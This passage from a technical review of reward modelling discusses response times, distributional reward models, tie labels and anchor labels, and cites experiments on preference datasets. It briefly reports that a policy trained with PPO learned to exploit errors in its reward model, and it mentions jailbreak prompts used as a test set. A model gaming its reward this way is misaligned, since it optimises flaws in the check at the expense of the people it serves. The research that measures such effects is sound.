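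If the random variation is symmetric, response times can also show which of two preferences is stronger. If the more popular option receives a share p of the choices, the right measure is the time by which a fraction (1 − p)/p of the choices of that option have occurred, rather than the average time. This is the 67th percentile for a 60% vote and the 11th for a 90% vote. By symmetry, people take this long when the difference in utility is twice its average, so a shorter time means a larger average difference. A developer would need many timed choices on each pair to estimate this time.

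The theorem can also apply to a population whose members have different utilities, but only if utility relates to response time in the same way for everyone. A minority should choose faster if its members care more, but also if they read faster.

The theory predicts that the 100 annotators will choose slowly on the recipe and quickly on the novel. The prediction could easily fail, because someone who doesn't care about a recipe may click immediately. The annotators who guess at the calculation are in a hurry, so they also choose quickly. A fast, evenly split vote could therefore mean that people firmly disagree or that they made no effort.

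*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) deals with some of these problems by comparing response times only within groups of similar choices, such as those by one annotator. It ranks the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give faster choices larger margins. Only the order of the times is used, so a single very slow answer has limited influence. For a group with one comparison, the loss reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

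On synthetic data, the method needed 61–83% as much data as a Bradley-Terry model to match its performance. Shuffling the response times removed the advantage, which confirms that it came from the times. But the times were simulated on the assumption that annotators respond faster when their preferences are stronger, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with real annotators.

For language models, Kaufmann and colleagues measured preference strength by agreement between annotators instead of response time, so strong but opposite preferences count as weak. Even with perfect timing data, a single score per response couldn't represent these opposing preferences.

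### Strength ratings and annotator identifiers

Ratings of preference strength can separate the recipe from the novel. But people use the scale differently, and a single strong answer doesn't prove that a preference is stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people did not repeat about a quarter of their "much better" choices. Some pairs in MultiPref with strong votes on both sides might therefore look less divided if the same annotators judged them again. Anchor labels, which rate a response on an absolute scale, add different information, mainly useful to reward models with a spread of scores.

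An annotator identifier lets a developer link a person's labels across different pairs. If someone chooses blunt comments on 18 of 20 chapters, they probably have a lasting taste for bluntness. Because each pair is new to them, they can't simply repeat an answer they remember. But the developer has to assume that bluntness explains the choices, when the blunt comments might also have been shorter or more accurate. Identifiers add nothing if each person labels only one pair, and the developer still can't tell how people differ on a particular pair unless several people label it.

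## Whether a reward model that outputs a spread solves the problem

A Bradley-Terry reward model gives each response a single number, which cannot show that people disagree about the response. A distributional reward model outputs a range of possible scores instead. It could give the blunt and gentle comments on the novel chapter the same average score with a wide spread, and both versions of the pancake recipe the same average with a narrow spread. The margin between the averages would still be zero in both cases, but the spreads would differ. Whether training produces such spreads depends on the labels, and anonymous forced choices constrain the spreads very little.

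### Two ways to output a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed two versions. Their mean-and-variance model has two outputs for each response, a mean r and a standard deviation s. It treats the score as a random draw from a normal distribution and assumes that the annotator chooses the response with the higher draw. If the draws are independent,

P(A chosen over B) = Φ( (r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) )

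where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, is an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. The loss on a comparison is −log of the probability that the model gave to the recorded choice. This is Thurstone's model with a spread that can vary between responses. If the means are 1 apart, the predicted vote is 92% when both deviations are 0.5 and 64% when both are 2.

The categorical model uses ten fixed scores, evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and outputs a probability for each. Its loss is

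−log Σᵢ Σⱼ p(i | chosen) × p(j | rejected) × w(i, j)

where w is 1 if score i is higher than score j, 1/2 if they are equal and 0 if i is lower. The double sum is the probability that a draw for the chosen response beats a draw for the rejected one. Unlike a normal distribution, this version can have two separate peaks, such as a high score from half the population and a low score from the rest.

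Votes can carry some information about spread when a response faces opponents of different quality. The table shows the predicted vote for a response with a mean of 0 if every opponent has a deviation of 0.5.

| Opponent's mean | Response with deviation 0.5 | Response with deviation 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 99.8% | 74% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 26% |

The response with the wide spread loses some votes to weak responses and wins some against strong ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested whether models can learn this pattern in training, using invented responses numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, everybody's utility for a response equalled its number. Above 0.8, the utility was twice the number for half the population and zero for the other half. Their models correctly output much wider spreads above 0.8.

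### A test with two sets of instructions

The researchers then used HH-RLHF, in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. The reward model isn't told which instruction an annotator followed, so the instruction is hidden context. At first the models could predict it from the prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness data are attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the dataset according to the opposite instruction.

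To measure the effect of hidden context, they calculated the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the responses' means:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within a response)

| Labels | Mean-and-variance model | Categorical model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

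Both models gave a clearly lower r² when the instructions conflicted, but the value depends heavily on the model. On the helpfulness labels alone, the mean-and-variance model attributes 11% of the variance to hidden context and the categorical model attributes 37%. A developer could use the same model to compare datasets but couldn't treat a single r² value as a measure of disagreement.

The researchers also created this conflict deliberately. GPT-3.5 agreed with the human annotators only 63% of the time when it followed the same instruction, so the relabelling may have added errors as well as conflict, and either would lower r².

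### Scoring a response by its low end

A developer can use the spread to avoid responses that might be very bad. Risk-averse scoring ranks responses by a low percentile of the distribution instead of the mean. In the mean-and-variance model, the first percentile is r − 2.33s, so a wide spread greatly lowers a response's score.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. One response in each pair was safe and the other harmful. They also measured how often each reward model, trained on the mixed data, picked the more helpful response to harmless prompts.

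| Reward model | Harmful response preferred | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, by first percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, by first percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The categorical model with risk-averse scoring, which ranks responses by a low percentile of their predicted scores, preferred the harmful response on about 25 pairs, compared with 47 for the standard model. When responses were ranked by mean score instead, both distributional models did worse than the standard one, so the improvement came entirely from using the low percentile. This is an early result from a small set of known jailbreaks and a 7-billion-parameter model, but the mechanism makes sense, because a harmful answer scores well for helpfulness and badly for harmlessness,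 which gives it a wide spread.

Risk aversion suits this case because the developer wants harmlessness to work as a veto. It would also favour response C from the earlier example, the compromise that everyone finds fairly good, even if the larger group made up 85% of users and A had the higher average utility.

The same rule can hurt a minority. In the earlier example of college applicants, suppose that information about Pell Grants lowers the utility of 80% of users by 1 and raises that of the other 20% by 10. The average gain is 1.2, with a standard deviation of 4.4. Under a normal distribution, the first percentile is −9.0, compared with 0 for leaving the information out. A risk-averse reward model would therefore score leaving it out higher, at the first percentile or any other below about the 39th. If the spread comes from label noise, risk aversion penalises responses that are hard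 to judge, such as a long but correct proof.

### What pairwise votes leave open

The mean-and-variance formula gives 50% whenever the two means are equal, whatever the deviations are. If the model is right, an even vote therefore implies equal means but gives no information about the spread. The novel and the recipe both produce an even vote, and the model fits both equally well with narrow or wide spreads.

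Even the claim about the means depends on assuming a normal distribution. A proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues compares two populations in which everyone's utility for A is 0. In the first, utility for B is 3 for half the people and −1 for the rest. In the second, it is 1 for half and −3 for the rest. Both populations split 50/50 between A and B, but B's average utility is 1 in the first and −1 in the second.

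Uneven votes leave a gap too. Fang and colleagues prove that two changes to a mean-and-variance model never alter its predictions:

- adding the same constant to every mean
- multiplying every mean and every deviation by the same positive number

Adding the same constant to every mean leaves the predicted votes unchanged, as it does with Bradley-Terry scores. Unlike Bradley-Terry scores, the means and standard deviations can also all be multiplied by the same positive factor without changing the predictions, because the factor cancels from the fraction inside Φ. For example, means of 0 and 1 with standard deviations of 0.5 predict the same vote as means of 0 and 10 with standard deviations of 5.

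The scale factor can also differ between prompts, because annotators compare only responses to the same prompt. A reward model could double every mean and deviation for fiction and halve them for cooking without changing any predicted vote. Larger deviations for fiction therefore wouldn't show that people disagree more about fiction than about cooking. In practice, one network produces all the outputs and may keep the scale fairly steady across prompts, but fitting the votes doesn't require it.

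Comparing more responses to the same prompt helps, but most datasets don't include enough of them. Three responses have three means and three deviations, which leaves four unknowns once the developer fixes the constant and the factor, but comparing them gives only three vote shares. Getting as many vote shares as unknowns takes at least four responses, all compared with each other.

Even if the developer had enough comparisons to determine the spread, it would still mix disagreement with noise, because hidden context, as Siththaranjan and colleagues define it, includes both. In the earlier example with three responses, a population with an opposed minority of 30% produced the same votes as one where 60% of people picked at random, so any distributional model would fit the same spreads to both. The impossibility theorem of Saravanan and colleagues covers every calculation on anonymous forced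 choices, including this one, so a better-shaped distribution would not help, although repeated labels would.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, object that a normal distribution has only one peak, whereas opinions of a response may have several. Their model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a language model's representation of the prompt and response, until one reward remains. Repeating this gives many sampled rewards, which together can form a distribution of any shape. They report that on responses with repeated human annotations, the output had more distinct peaks as disagreement grew.

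One version learns from absolute ratings, which contain information that votes lack. The other learns from pairs, which have no ratings, so the researchers give the chosen response an artificial reward one point above the rejected response's, with the two centred on zero. They also add a Bradley-Terry loss. Leaving that loss aside, a response that wins half of its comparisons would have a target of 0.5 half the time and −0.5 the rest. A perfect fit would have two equal peaks for the blunt comment and for each version of the recipe, even though nobody has an opinion about the recipe.

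### Training on ties and strength of preference

Zhang and colleagues kept the normal distribution but used labels with more information. Their model predicts whether an annotator will call two responses tied, or find one slightly or significantly better. It treats the difference between the two scores as normally distributed, with mean r(A) − r(B) and variance

s(A)² + s(B)² − 2ρ × s(A) × s(B)

A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. The model includes a correlation ρ because someone who likes one response will often like a similar one. During training, ρ is proportional to the share of annotators who called the pair a tie. The loss is the KL divergence between the predicted distribution of answers and the annotators' actual answers.

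The fixed cut-offs determine the scale, because doubling every mean and standard deviation now changes the predicted number of ties. They also make evenly split pairs informative. If the means are equal and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts ties 68% of the time and almost no significant preferences, which fits the recipe. With a standard deviation of 3, it predicts ties 13% of the time and a significant preference 31% of the time in each direction, which is closer to the novel.

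To find contested pairs, the researchers calculated

|r(A) − r(B)| − λ × (s(A) + s(B))

and treated low values as signs of disagreement, with λ tuned on 500 other pairs. They also trained a classifier that predicts the distribution of HelpSteer2's ratings from 1 to 5. It marks a response as divisive when the probabilities of a 1 and a 5 have a high product.

| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
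|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier mean-and-variance loss | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Ties and preference strength | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Classifier of ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

All of these detected contested pairs better than the single-score reward models, whose detection scores were below 0.5. The new mean-and-variance model also predicted preferences about as accurately as a Bradley-Terry model. Its advantage over the earlier loss is clear for accuracy but negligible for detection on HelpSteer2. The two methods differ in several ways, including labels, correlation and loss, so the results don't show how much the richer labels contributed.

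A detector with an AUROC of 0.648 cannot reliably identify individual contested pairs. Suppose 15% of pairs are contested, and the detector's scores for contested and uncontested pairs follow bell curves of the same width. Out of 1,000 pairs, a threshold that flags a fifth of the uncontested pairs would flag about 57 of the 150 contested pairs and 170 of the 850 uncontested ones.

Even a weak detector can help people choose which prompts to review. Zhang and colleagues ran the classifier on five language models' responses to the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that uses a language model as judge. They then read the 50 prompts with the most divisive responses. On 21 of them, the models differed over whether to comply or refuse, and the judge always preferred compliance. Another eight were ambiguous. The researchers don't report how common these problems are in a random sample of prompts.

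These labels still can't separate disagreement from every kind of noise. If hurried annotators guess at the calculation and click "significantly better" at random, their labels look just like those for the novel.

### Two anchor labels for each response

Fang and colleagues address the missing scale by labeling single responses. Each response gets two yes-or-no labels, for whether its quality exceeds a low threshold t₁ and a high threshold t₂. Together the labels sort responses into bad, normal and good. Fang and colleagues prove that these labels, which they call anchors, determine both the mean and the deviation.

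The proof takes a few lines. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that a response exceeds each threshold, then under the normal model

q₁ = Φ((r − t₁)/s) and q₂ = Φ((r − t₂)/s)

Let z₁ and z₂ be the values at which Φ equals q₁ and q₂. Then r − t₁ = s × z₁ and r − t₂ = s × z₂. Subtracting one equation from the other removes r and gives

s = (t₂ − t₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = t₁ + s × z₁

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. A response that exceeds the lower threshold 84% of the time and the upper one 16% of the time has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. A response that exceeds them 60% and 40% of the time also has a mean of 0, but its standard deviation is about 3.9. Comparing the two responses directly would produce an even vote, which wouldn't reveal the difference in spread.

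Training minimizes the sum of two losses. The first compares the model's predicted votes with soft labels. The second, which has a weight of 0.1, compares its predicted probabilities of bad, normal and good with the anchors. Fang and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true means and deviations as both datasets grow, at a rate that depends on the smaller dataset. In simulations, the anchored model recovered the means and deviations, while the same model without anchors did not. The anchored model's estimates became less accurate as the researchers corrupted up to 40% of the anchors, but they were still better than those of the model without anchors.

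In the first real-data experiment, the researchers compared soft and majority labels by training ordinary Bradley-Terry models of three sizes on MultiPref. They measured accuracy on RewardBench and the Brier score (lower is better) on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences.

| Model size | RewardBench accuracy, majority labels | RewardBench accuracy, soft labels | PPE-P Brier score, majority labels | PPE-P Brier score, soft labels |
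|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 58.6% | 44.7% | 0.288 | 0.248 |
| 3 billion | 75.9% | 71.7% | 0.295 | 0.236 |
| 8 billion | 69.0% | 72.6% | 0.275 | 0.234 |

Soft labels improved the predicted probabilities at every size, though they lowered RewardBench accuracy for the two smaller models. With majority labels, the Brier scores were worse than the 0.25 a model would get by always predicting 50%. However, majority labels gave the better PPE-P score when the 8-billion-parameter model was trained on HelpSteer2 (0.235 against 0.248).

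Adding anchors usually helped further. For the largest model on MultiPref, adding them to a mean-and-variance model raised RewardBench accuracy from 78.3% to between 80.7% and 83.1%, depending on the anchors' source. PPE-P accuracy hardly changed, at 60.9% without anchors and 60.5–61.3% with them. On HelpSteer2, anchors made little difference to RewardBench accuracy but raised PPE-P accuracy by about one percentage point.

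The researchers also used the 3-billion-parameter reward models to choose responses from a small language model and to train it. UltraRM-13b, a larger reward model, supplied the "gold" score that stood in for true quality. In best-of-N selection from up to 64 responses, the anchored models chose responses with higher gold scores than the other reward models did. Ranking responses by a lower percentile raised the gold score further.

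They then trained the policy with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The anchored models still gave good results throughout. The gold score soon fell with either the unanchored mean-and-variance model or the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels, because the policy learned to exploit errors in the reward model. The score did not fall in this way with the Bradley-Terry model trained on soft labels.

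These are improvements in reward modelling, but UltraRM-13b gives each response only one score. If half of the users want bluntness and half want gentleness, a higher gold score doesn't show that either group is better off.

### Whose disagreement the anchors measure

The anchors in these experiments came from models rather than people. Some came from Skywork's reward model and others from two DeepSeek language models, which rated each response for qualities such as accuracy and completeness. The researchers set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the resulting scores, so about half of all responses counted as normal.

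The identification proof requires the probability that a response exceeds each threshold when its perceived quality varies. In the simulations, the researchers drew the anchors from such a distribution of perceived quality. But Skywork gives a response the same score every time, and they ran DeepSeek at temperature 0, which removes deliberate randomness from its output. Each response therefore has one fixed label, however much people disagree about it. A response that always counts as normal has q₁ = 1 and q₂ = 0, which implies a deviation of zero. Any spread the network learns from such anchors mostly reflects how hard the machine's score is to predict from the text.

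The human votes also affect the spread, mainly when they conflict with the anchors. Suppose Skywork's scores make A good and B bad, which puts their means at least 2 apart if the thresholds are −1 and 1. If only 60% of people choose A, fitting that vote requires a combined deviation, √(s(A)² + s(B)²), of about 8. A deviation that large is a sign of human disagreement, but its size depends on how far the votes depart from Skywork's scores. If both comments on the novel count as normal, equal means and almost no spread fit both the anchors and the even vote.

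Fang and colleagues count a tie as half a vote for each response and discard pairs in which each response gets exactly 50% of the vote. Their training data therefore excludes both pairs that all four annotators call a tie and pairs that split the annotators two against two.

Another problem is that DeepSeek is instructed not to let length or style bias its ratings. Differences over length and detail were the most common cause of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues found among human annotators, so an AI judge that followed the instructions would ignore much of what people disagree about.

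The anchors may therefore help mainly because the reward model learns which responses are good from a stronger model's scores. Skywork's model scores 93.1% on RewardBench by itself, and the Bradley-Terry baselines had no access to its scores. A fairer test would give them the same anchors. The benefit goes beyond simple copying, because the 8-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref reached 83.1% with anchors from the smaller DeepSeek judge, which scored only 81.7%. Fang and colleagues also show that anchors weaken the correlation between the learned means and deviations. The direct test would be to compare the deviations with how much annotators disagreed about each response, which they don't do.

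Developers could train an AI judge to predict how people vote. But the target for such a judge in *Judging with Confidence* (2025) is the pooled preference probability, which is 50% for both the novel and the recipe.

Anchors from people would be more informative. If half of a group rated the blunt comment good and the other half rated it bad, it would exceed both thresholds 50% of the time, so z₁ and z₂ would be equal and the formula would give an infinite deviation. A normal distribution can't represent two opposed groups, but an infinite deviation would clearly mark the response as contested. If everybody rated both versions of the recipe normal, their deviations would be zero. Human anchors could therefore separate the novel from the recipe. They could not separate the novel from the calculation if hurried annotators rated the calculation's answers at random. Some of the spread would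 also come from people who are more generous with the label "good".

A wide spread for each response also doesn't mean that people disagree about which is better. Take two blunt comments on the same chapter, each with a standard deviation of 3 because some writers love bluntness and others hate it. Suppose one is clearer and its mean score is 1 point higher. If the scores were independent, the clearer comment would win 59% of votes. If each writer's scores for the two comments had a correlation of 0.95, it would win 85%. To estimate that correlation, a developer needs the same people to rate both comments and a record of who gave each rating.
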